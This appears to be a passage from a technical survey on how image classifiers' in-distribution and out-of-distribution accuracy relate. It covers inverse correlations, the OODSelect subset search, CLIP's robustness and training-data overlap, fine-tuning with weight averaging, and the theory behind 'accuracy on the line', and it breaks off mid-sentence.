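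Earlier surveys had almost never reported an inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for one on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds, froze them, and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

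They then trained 24,000 more with a method designed to produce variety. It trains 24 copies of the last layer side by side and minimises

loss = classification loss + 10 × similarity between the copies' gradients.

A copy's gradient measures how strongly its output responds to each feature of the image, so the second term pushes the copies to rely on different features.

For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised ID accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The effect is small among the ordinary classifiers, which differ by only a point or two of ID accuracy. The deliberately varied classifiers cover a much wider range, and among them OOD accuracy clearly rises with ID accuracy, peaks and then falls.

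Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because of the models they chose. In their own data, the falling trends disappeared when they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The plot then showed a vertical band of models with the same ID accuracy and scattered OOD accuracy. Selecting models by ID score has the same effect. They criticise a benchmark study that tuned every method for ID accuracy, ended up with all of them at 98–99%, and then reported no correlation.

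They also tested five other datasets, using standard training methods and recording accuracy after every pass through the training data. They report inverse correlations on four: abstracts of scientific preprints from a later period, birds on misleading backgrounds, toxic internet comments, and yearbook portraits from a later period. On the fifth, hospital readmissions, the correlation was mostly positive.

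These four cases aren't equally strong. The bird images are composites constructed to include the reversal. For the birds and the comments, the "OOD" score is accuracy on the worst-scoring group, a harsher measure than average accuracy on a new source. The portraits show a mostly positive trend, with a small trade-off among the best models. The preprints are the best additional example, because time alone produced the shift and the trade-off was clear within and between training methods.

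The criticism that the surveys sampled too narrow a range of models doesn't invalidate the linear trends they found, since networks trained on CIFAR-10 stayed on the line throughout training. Miller and colleagues didn't use a method that forces models to differ from one another, so models that ordinary training never produces could still show an inverse pattern, but a developer is unlikely to end up with such a model by accident.

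Teney and colleagues suggest that as shifts grow from mild to extreme, the relationship between ID and OOD scores changes from a rising line to scatter, then to a falling line, and finally to uniformly low OOD scores. They describe this ordering as informal and acknowledge that nobody can tell in advance where a task will fall on it, or knows how common inverse correlations are. Whatever the answers, they advise developers to score several checkpoints on shifted data before choosing one, because the checkpoint with the best ID score may not be the one that works best after the shift.

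### Searching a test set for images that reverse the trend

Across models, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can be positively correlated on a whole test set but negatively correlated on a subset of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such subsets.

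1. Train N models on the same ID data, varying architecture, pre-training and training settings, and measure each model's ID accuracy. N was between 710 and 4,200, depending on the dataset.
2. Run every model on all d images in the OOD test set. Record the results in a matrix Z with N rows and d columns, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i is right on image j and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Let s be a list of d zeros and ones that marks S of the images. The accuracy of model i on the marked images is then (Zs)ᵢ / S.
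4. Find the s that makes the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the marked images as low as possible, with both accuracies on the probit scale.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. Salaudeen and colleagues instead let each entry of s take any value between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²,

where the second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. They used 60% of the models for this search and 20% to choose among its results. The correlations they report come from the remaining 20%.

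The correlation at a new location in Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife camera photographs, was 0.89 over all 6,122 images and −0.77 over a selected 1,000. For chest X-rays from an institution absent from the training data, it was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 over a selected 55,000. The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for the same number of X-rays, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both values are negative.

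For each test set, the next table shows the largest subset on which the Pearson correlation was −0.3 or lower, using the appendix figures. The last column gives the Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| OOD test set | Size | Correlation, full set | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
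| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Three studies of Camelyon17 have reached different results. Salaudeen and colleagues found a strong positive correlation across 944 models on the full test sets, Miller and colleagues found no usable linear trend, and Teney and colleagues found an inverse correlation. This supports Teney and colleagues' view that the choice of models can determine which pattern appears.

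For comparison, Salaudeen and colleagues also tested random subsets and subsets of the images that the most models misclassified. Random subsets of reasonable size kept the full set's positive correlation. Small subsets of the most-misclassified images mostly gave a correlation near zero, which the researchers take as evidence that OODSelect isn't just picking out difficult or mislabelled images.

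### Does the search create its own result?

An obvious objection is that a subset chosen for its negative correlation will have one. The better models will have missed some of the tens of thousands of candidate images by chance.

Salaudeen and colleagues reply mainly that they measured the correlation on models that were not used in the search. If the better models had misclassified an image only by chance, new models wouldn't repeat the pattern. The chest X-ray result also held when the two groups of models came from different architecture families, such as ResNets for the search and vision transformers for the test, although the strength of the correlation changed. The search doesn't always succeed. On the PACS sketches it found only 250 images, and the rank correlation on those images is positive.

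This answers the claim that the result is pure chance, but several weaker versions of the objection remain. The experiment tested new models on the same images, so it shows that other models from the same population will struggle with those particular images. It provides no rule for recognising new images of the same kind, which a hospital or robot operator would need. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such a rule with only partial success. A label for miscellaneous pleural (lung-lining) conditions applied to 68% of the selected X-rays, against 61% of the full set, a real difference but too small to identify the problem cases. Automatic descriptions of the selected wildlife photographs mentioned frost, motion blur and glare, but the method gave inconsistent results. Selecting the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, didn't find the reversed subsets either.

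A few unusual models may also account for some of the most striking correlations. On the 1,000 Terra Incognita images, the correlation is −0.77, but the rank correlation is only −0.22, and for hospital 5 the two have opposite signs. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations leaves their conclusions unchanged. This holds for the toxic comments and for the X-rays, where both measures reach −0.99 on 30,000 images. For Terra Incognita, the 1,500-image subset is better evidence than the headline 1,000-image subset because both measures are clearly negative.

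The correlation describes average accuracy over the subset of 55,000 X-rays, which make up 77% of the test set. It doesn't show that better models do worse on 77% of patients, because a core of images on which they do much worse can outweigh many others on which they do no worse, or even slightly better.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out. In a task with two answers, a better model is more often marked wrong on mislabeled images, so label noise alone can in theory reverse the trend. The comparison with the most-misclassified images doesn't settle this. When that subset is very small, almost every model probably gets every image wrong, which leaves almost no variation to correlate. In larger subsets the correlation is sometimes negative. It is −0.44 on the 7,500 most-misclassified X-rays. On the 2,500 most-misclassified images from hospital 5, the rank correlation is −0.74, compared with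 +0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose.

Salaudeen and colleagues also report some evidence against the label explanation. They tested vision-language models that had not trained on the ID data for these tasks. Across those models, accuracy on the ID data and on the selected images rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If wrong labels were the cause, they should have penalised the better vision-language models too. The more likely cause is something the other models learned from the ID training data, at least where the vision-language models are good enough at the task for a meaningful comparison.

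In their conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive trend "can be an artifact" of pooling unlike images. This wording fits the evidence better than the preprint's "is often", because the case for an artifact is strong for the X-rays and the comments but weak for the sketches and hospital 5.

### Whether benchmarks on the line test the right thing

Models that rely on a shortcut will pass a robustness test if the shortcut works as well in the test set as in the training set. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks for robustness to spurious correlations have this flaw, and they treat the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy as a sign of it.

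They reason that ordinary training teaches models to use any pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data. If such a pattern reversed in the OOD data, models that relied on it more would score higher on ID data and lower on OOD data. A strong positive correlation between the two scores therefore implies that the test contains no reversal large enough to matter. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states that for a test to be valid, the non-causal pattern must either reverse in the OOD data or become much less informative there.

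Coloured handwritten digits meet this condition. In the version used in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), colour predicts the correct label in two groups of images and the wrong one in a third. Standard methods have high accuracy on the first two groups and do badly on the third.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of X-rays in which many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. Testing it on a second hospital's X-rays wouldn't expose the problem if those patients had tubes too, and the model's two scores could still fit the linear trend.

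The argument is convincing when the goal is to find out whether a training method removes shortcuts, because a model can pass these benchmarks while still relying on them. It is less convincing as a general judgment of the benchmarks. A developer may only want to predict average accuracy at a site much like the test site, and if the shortcut also holds there, the benchmark result is an accurate prediction.

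A harmful reversal breaks the linear trend, but too few independent test images might also scatter the points, so a broken trend doesn't prove that a reversal occurred. The recommendation to prefer benchmarks without the trend therefore needs a further check that some identifiable pattern reverses, as colour does in the digits.

### Failures that cancel out in an average

Average accuracy can also hide changes within a single model. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, compare a classifier's answers on the original and altered versions of the same image. If h is the share of images that go from right to wrong and r the share that go from wrong to right, then

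drop in accuracy = h − r.

A 2-point drop in accuracy could mean that 2% of images newly fail and none improve, or that 10% newly fail and 8% improve. In the second case, the average hides most of the new failures. Accuracy also misses drops in confidence that don't change the answer. If a system acts only on answers above a confidence threshold, such a drop can stop it from acting on a correct answer.

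This shows that averages can hide failures on individual images, but that follows from arithmetic alone. Wei and colleagues don't give an overall rate of hidden failures in the main text, so their paper isn't evidence that such failures are common.

Their experiments do show that failures are partly predictable image by image. They took images that a classifier got right and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct category under 18 synthetic corruptions. They then tested the classifier on photographs of the same images displayed on a screen or printed on paper. Across 44 classifiers and mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest average probability contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. When they ranked images by the classifier's confidence on the original image instead, the lowest 20% contained 58% and 36%.

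Much of this advantage came from the individual image rather than its category. When Wei and colleagues swapped the scores of images within the same category, the chance that a failing image ranked as riskier than a non-failing one fell from about 85% to 55% on screen and from 80% to 58% in print, where guessing would give 50%. Under the harshest print conditions, even the unswapped scores reached only 51%.

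## Experiments that change how image models are trained

Researchers train models that differ in only one respect to find out why a few models lie above the trend line. They designed most of these experiments to explain the robustness of CLIP, the first model to lie far above the line on many natural shifts.

### CLIP's advantage

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that each image's vector lies closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify an image zero-shot, CLIP compares it with one caption per category, such as "a photo of a banana", and returns the category whose caption is closest.

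The best zero-shot CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Its accuracy fell by 6 points on ImageNetV2, about half the usual drop. Across seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models had a robustness gap up to 75% smaller than ImageNet classifiers of the same accuracy. Some of this advantage comes from being able to change the captions for each test set. When Radford and colleagues wrote the captions with each test set's own category names instead of ImageNet's, average effective robustness (ρ) rose by 5 points, with most of the gain coming from a few test sets whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

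CLIP may be more robust because a model that never trained on ImageNet can't have learned shortcuts that work only there. Radford and colleagues tested this by freezing CLIP's image encoder and fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. It rose on ImageNetV2 but fell on four others, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). CLIP lost almost all of its advantage in ρ, though it kept more when the researchers used fewer ImageNet images per category.

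So CLIP loses its advantage when it is trained on ImageNet, but this doesn't show where the advantage came from, because CLIP also differs from earlier classifiers in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions and its training objective.

### Data, captions or training objective

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these differences one at a time. To isolate the effect of captions, they built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's labeled training images. They then trained a ResNet-50 on these images twice, once with the captions (as in CLIP) and once with the category labels.

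The caption-trained and label-trained models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not ρ. *Interpreting CLIP* also reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions aren't robust. The caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and the label-trained model 48.7%, so comparing their robustness depends on the trend line to correct for a large difference in accuracy.

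The second experiment did the reverse, removing the text encoder while keeping a dataset that yields a robust CLIP model. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the 15 million images of YFCC-15M without their captions. They fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category, using the captions only to find and label these images by word search. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under distribution shift. CLIP trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar ρ.

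Two other candidates had little effect:

- **The wording of the captions used at test time.** Across more than a hundred variations, some prompts raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy. Answering some images at random has the same effect, because random guesses are no worse under shift.
- **The contrastive objective**, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Several image-only methods of this kind, trained on ImageNet, had little or no ρ.

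Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause. They have direct evidence against captions and the training objective as the main cause, but they dismissed the number of images by citing earlier work, in which Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues trained on random subsets of existing datasets. They also did not test which property of the web images matters. They call the web data more diverse, but it differs from ImageNet in many ways.

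Later work supports the emphasis on data but suggests that captions also help slightly. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) used DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and other kinds of picture of the same categories. Ordinary classifiers became more robust as their training images included more kinds of picture. Those trained only on natural images scored 32.6% on paintings, 15.0% on sketches and 0.7% on very quick drawings. CLIP models trained on the same images were consistently slightly more robust, perhaps because captions contain more information than labels. However, the classifiers sometimes did as well on a kind of picture left out of training.

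Captions also change what an encoder learns in ways that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and the image-only method DINO on the same data with the same architecture. The two models had similar ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP's features responded more to object categories and text, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. This experiment didn't measure ρ, so it doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues.

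### Was the test still out-of-distribution?

If the training data explain CLIP's results, those results may be less impressive than they seem, because CLIP, like SigLIP 2, may have trained on pictures similar to those in the test.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It classified about 35% of sketches correctly when nothing in the training data resembled them closely, and up to 69% when the training data contained a near-copy.

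They then removed the similar images and trained again. They measured the similarity s of two images by the angle between their vectors in a CLIP encoder. For each test image t, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image x for which

s(t, x) > max s(t, x′), with x′ ranging over ImageNet's training images.

Deleting images from the web data left no test image with a closer match there than in ImageNet. For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant removing 8.3 million of about 201 million images (a deduplicated version of LAION plus ImageNet). Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A classifier trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would get roughly 14% on the sketches, so the closest matches accounted for only about 5 points of the 36-point advantage. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 3.4 points.

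The deletion left many other sketches in place. For a test sketch of a dog, it might remove a close match but leave sketches of cats and horses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, and said that removing all sketches would require a reliable way to decide what counts as a sketch.

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built one in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions such as drawings simplify it. Using classifiers trained on these labels, they found that the earlier "pruned" data still contained at least 11 million renditions. They then set the classifiers' thresholds so that about 98% of the selected images were truly natural, extracted 57 million images, and trained CLIP on them. For comparison,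 they also trained it on two other sets of the same size. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training set, 57 million images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random sample of the web data | 37.6 | 40.7 |

When the training data excluded renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The drop was larger, from 39.6% to 17.8%, after the team removed natural images that were mistakenly included in the rendition test sets. The pattern held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that adding more photographs alone would close the gap.

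Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that this directly challenges their 2023 paper. The measurements are compatible, though. Together they suggest that CLIP needs to have trained on plenty of sketches, whatever their subject, but not on a near-copy of the test sketch. It can then apply what it learned about sketches in general to an object it knows mostly from photographs. Photographs help a little, since CLIP needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions when its training set contained more photographs.

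Most of CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings and paintings came from training data that made the test less out-of-distribution. The same explanation hasn't been shown to work for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, where CLIP trained only on natural images had about the same ρ as CLIP trained on the full mixture. Removing the closest matches also had almost no effect on those sets, and ObjectNet accuracy only fell from 44.0% to 43.7%. The explanation may still apply if web photographs show more rooms and camera angles than ImageNet does. Testing that would require removing, for example, every photograph of a chair lying on its side, and neither study tried anything like this.

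CLIP's advantage also doesn't extend to every shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP isn't robust to synthetic shifts. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large encoders from OpenAI and Meta on nine common edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that the encoders were generally not robust and that the edits lowered accuracy on tasks that used the encoders' output.

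### Measuring against two ID test sets

The same dispute affects how to calculate ρ. Shi and colleagues, who showed that the choice of ID test set can reverse a comparison, propose using one ID test set for each training source. With two sources, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b),

where x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on images held out from the web data, which they labelled by matching captions to category names. The fitted line becomes a plane, and ρ is the shifted accuracy minus the height of the plane.

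Researchers trained models on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images and on mixtures of the two. They measured effective robustness (ρ), which is a model's accuracy under distribution shift beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicts. When the prediction used only ImageNet accuracy, the LAION models' ρ averaged 5.96 points over four natural shifts. When it used accuracy on both the ImageNet and LAION test sets, the average was 0.00. For models trained on YFCC, adding a second test set lowered the average from 2.59 to 0.77 points. Using two test sets also predicted shifted accuracy much better, raising the share of variation explained on ImageNet-R from 22% to 98% among the ImageNet and LAION models.

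An average ρ near zero isn't surprising for models used to fit the plane, so models left out of the fit provide a better check. For the LAION-trained CLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded, which were left out, average ρ fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. This is strong evidence that the two ID accuracies together predict most of what had looked like extra robustness.

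Using held-out LAION images as a second test set changes what ρ measures. At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images are renditions, so accuracy on the held-out images probably depends partly on skill with drawings. Subtracting the accuracy it predicts therefore removes some of the benefit of having trained on drawings. The remaining ρ measures whether CLIP does better than its data would lead one to expect, and mostly it doesn't. That isn't evidence that CLIP gains nothing under shift, and a developer who needs to classify drawings can still expect it to do much better than an ImageNet classifier. But good results on drawings don't show that CLIP will do equally well on a kind of image missing from the web data.

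The method also requires a test set from each model's training distribution, which outsiders can't build for private data such as OpenAI's. And it assumes that the ID sets are much closer to each other than to the shifted sets, which is doubtful if one of the ID sets contains sketches.

### How fine-tuning reduces robustness

Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained encoder on images from their own task, and they do the same with robot policies. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares two ways to adapt a pre-trained model. Linear probing trains only the last layer, and full fine-tuning changes every weight. Averaged over ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy than linear probing (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower OOD accuracy (59.3% against 66.2%). When a CLIP model was adapted to ImageNet, full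 fine-tuning reached 52.4% on ImageNet-R, against 70.6% for linear probing.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features that the training images use and leaves others as they were. They prove this for a model that computes vᵀBx, where the matrix B extracts features from the input x and v is the head. With training inputs X and answers Y, the squared error is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to B is

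2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

If no training input has any component in some direction u, then Xu = 0, and training never changes how B treats that direction.

A made-up example shows why this causes errors. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is 0 in every training example. The pre-trained feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is correct up to scale, and the head multiplies it by v.

- Linear probing sets v to 2, and the model is then right on all inputs.
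- Full fine-tuning from v = 0 adjusts v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps it stops at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, while b₂ is still 1. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It is perfect on the training data and wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0.
- Full fine-tuning from v = 2 changes nothing, because no error is left to correct.

The last case suggests that fitting the head first and then fine-tuning everything would help. Kumar and colleagues found that this gave the best average accuracy both ID (85.7%) and OOD (68.9%), using about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

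The results fit the theory's predictions about when fine-tuning does harm. With a weaker pre-trained encoder, full fine-tuning beat linear probing under shift (71% against 66% on one animal dataset). It also did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely replicate the original datasets. Early stopping didn't solve the problem, as full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% against 67.1% for linear probing even when the researchers used OOD accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

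Direct evidence that uneven feature movement lowers OOD accuracy is weaker. In the linear model, features in directions the fine-tuning data doesn't use don't move at all. In a real network fine-tuned on the animal images, the features of OOD images moved 89% as far as those of ID images, so uneven movement may not be the whole reason that OOD accuracy falls. Fitting the head first did preserve the features, reducing both movements to less than a tenth of their original size.

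### Averaging old and new weights

Another remedy leaves fine-tuning as it is and corrects the result afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, take the weights θ₀ of the zero-shot model and the weights θ₁ of the fine-tuned one, and use

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

usually with α = 0.5. The method, called WiSE-FT, produces a single network that costs no more to run than either original. The table gives accuracies in percent for the largest CLIP model, with ImageNet as the fine-tuning data.

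| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Linear classifier only | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

The averaged model is more accurate than the fine-tuned model on every test set, and more accurate than the zero-shot model too. How much robustness it recovers depends on the measure. It recovers all of it as measured by average accuracy under distribution shift, which is 3.5 points higher than the zero-shot model's. It recovers about half as measured by the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average shifted accuracy, which was 3.2 points before fine-tuning, 17.6 after it and 9.9 after averaging.

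Averaging brought similar gains on other kinds of shift. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it added 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife cameras in new places, and 9.0 and 23.2 on the two tests of neighbouring video frames. ID accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points. Averaging helped on the satellite and wildlife shifts even though the zero-shot model's accuracy was below 30% on them.

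Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks normally gives a network that performs no better than chance. Averaging probably works here because the second network started from the first. Accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights, though Wortsman and colleagues leave open exactly why. The two networks also complement each other. If only the linear classifier has changed, averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs, and the result tends to match the more confident model's prediction. The zero-shot model was more confident on most of the shifted sets, and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

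Shi and colleagues tested the method under their stricter measure, using smaller CLIP models that they trained on LAION and fine-tuned on ImageNet. With both ID test sets in the baseline, average ρ was 2.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 after averaging. They draw no firm conclusion because the training distribution of an averaged network is unclear.

Later research has refined these remedies, but they are still needed. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) says that fine-tuning CLIP often notably reduces OOD robustness. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports preliminary experiments on DomainNet in which updating about 10% of the weights gave a good balance between learning the new task and staying robust. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) extends weight averaging beyond images to models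 that solve mathematics problems.

Fine-tuning can make a model less robust without the developer noticing, because ImageNet accuracy may barely change. In one of Wortsman and colleagues' comparisons, two runs differed only in learning rate, 0.00003 or 0.000003. Their ImageNet accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but their accuracies under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights removed the trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift, even at the higher learning rate. Developers can try several values of α, which sets the mix of the two sets of weights, without further training.

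## Theory: when scores move together, and what feedback changes for controllers

Training experiments show which changes move a model off the trend line, but they don't explain why so many models lie on a line. A small mathematical model explains how a line can arise and predicts some of the exceptions. Policies need further theory because their outputs affect their later inputs.

### Why the classical bound predicts no trend

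The older theory of distribution shift compares a model's accuracy on the training distribution D with its accuracy on a new distribution D′. As Miller and colleagues summarise it, its guarantees typically take the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d is a distance between the two distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any single event. With this choice the bound is immediate, because "model f is right" is an event.

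The bound limits how far each model's accuracy can move, but it doesn't require different models' accuracies to move together. Some classifiers lost about 14 points on ImageNetV2, so d must be at least roughly 0.14. Even at d = 0.14, the bound allows a classifier with 80% on ImageNet to score from 66% to 94% on ImageNetV2, and one with 85% to score from 71% to 99%, so the worse classifier on ImageNet could score higher on ImageNetV2. The bound makes OOD accuracy predictable only when d is close to zero, and in-distribution and OOD accuracy are then nearly equal. The surveys found that OOD accuracy was predictable even when it was far from in-distribution accuracy.

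### A model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues derive a line from much more specific assumptions. They assume two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of k numbers, equal to yμ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers +1 if θᵀx is positive and −1 otherwise.

The classifier is right when yθᵀx is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so

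acc_D = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Because the probit undoes Φ,

probit(acc_D) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now suppose the shift multiplies the class mean μ by α and the noise σ by γ. The numerator becomes αθᵀμ and the denominator γσ‖θ‖, so

probit(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · probit(acc_D).

The slope α/γ doesn't depend on the weights. Some classifiers have weights that line up better with μ than others, but the shift weakens the signal relative to the noise by the same factor for all of them. With α/γ = 0.7, the accuracies are as follows.

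| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.589 | 72.2% |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.897 | 81.5% |
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.151 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.628 | 94.8% |

The full version of the model also moves the class mean by a distance β in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this hardly affects a classifier whose weights don't depend on it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the departure from the line is at most

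(β / (γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / k).

Miller and colleagues' simulation used k = 100,000, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. With these values, and assuming σ = 1, the departure is at most 0.0043 with 95% probability, which is about a tenth of a percentage point at an accuracy of 81.5%. In the simulation, linear classifiers matched the prediction. Nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

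This setup is much simpler than real image classification. It has only two classes, and a classifier at chance level stays there under the shift, so every line passes through the 50% point, whereas lines fitted to real data also need an intercept. The theory explains how a line can arise, but nobody can measure α and γ for a shift like ImageNetV2 before testing models on it, so a developer can't use the theory to predict the slope for a new camera.

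### Changes that break the line

The derivation holds only if the noise has the same shape before and after the shift. Suppose two features identify the class. The first has a mean of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.01. A classifier that uses either feature alone has a probit of 1, or 84.1% accuracy.

If the shift multiplies both variances by 1.25, both classifiers fall to 81.4%. If it adds noise with a variance of 0.25 to each feature, the first classifier still gets 81.4%, but the second falls to 57.8% because the noise is large relative to the faint feature. ID accuracy alone can't distinguish the two classifiers. The contrast between the two shifts is consistent with the CIFAR-10 experiment in which noise with the same correlations as the images gave a much better linear fit than plain noise. Miller and colleagues also find that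 ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, improves robustness in this setting. A classifier needs large weights to use faint features, so the penalty discourages it from relying on them.

The shift's direction must also be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the weights can move the class mean against the weights, and the high-dimensional argument then no longer holds. Pre-training can break the independence helpfully, because the extra data may contain information about the shift. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 images without any CIFAR-10 training, the classifiers lay above the usual line. ImageNet models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 lay on the line. Similarly, CLIP lost its effective robustness when researchers fitted it to ImageNet.

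### How wrong labels can reverse the trend

Models with better ID accuracy can even have worse OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces this to a combination of wrong training labels and nuisance features, which are input features unrelated to the right answer.

A large network can often fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The true signal can't account for a wrong label, so the network memorises it using nuisance features of that example. On new ID data, the weights on those features do little harm because their effects mostly cancel. If a shift moves many nuisance features against the weights, the effects add up instead.

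Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. Let m be the number of nuisance features it uses, with weights between τ and M in absolute size. Let a be the average distance that the shift moves these features against the weights, σ the spread of the shift, and C the highest score that the classifier gives to any input. If C is at most mτa, the probability that the shift flips a positive answer is at least

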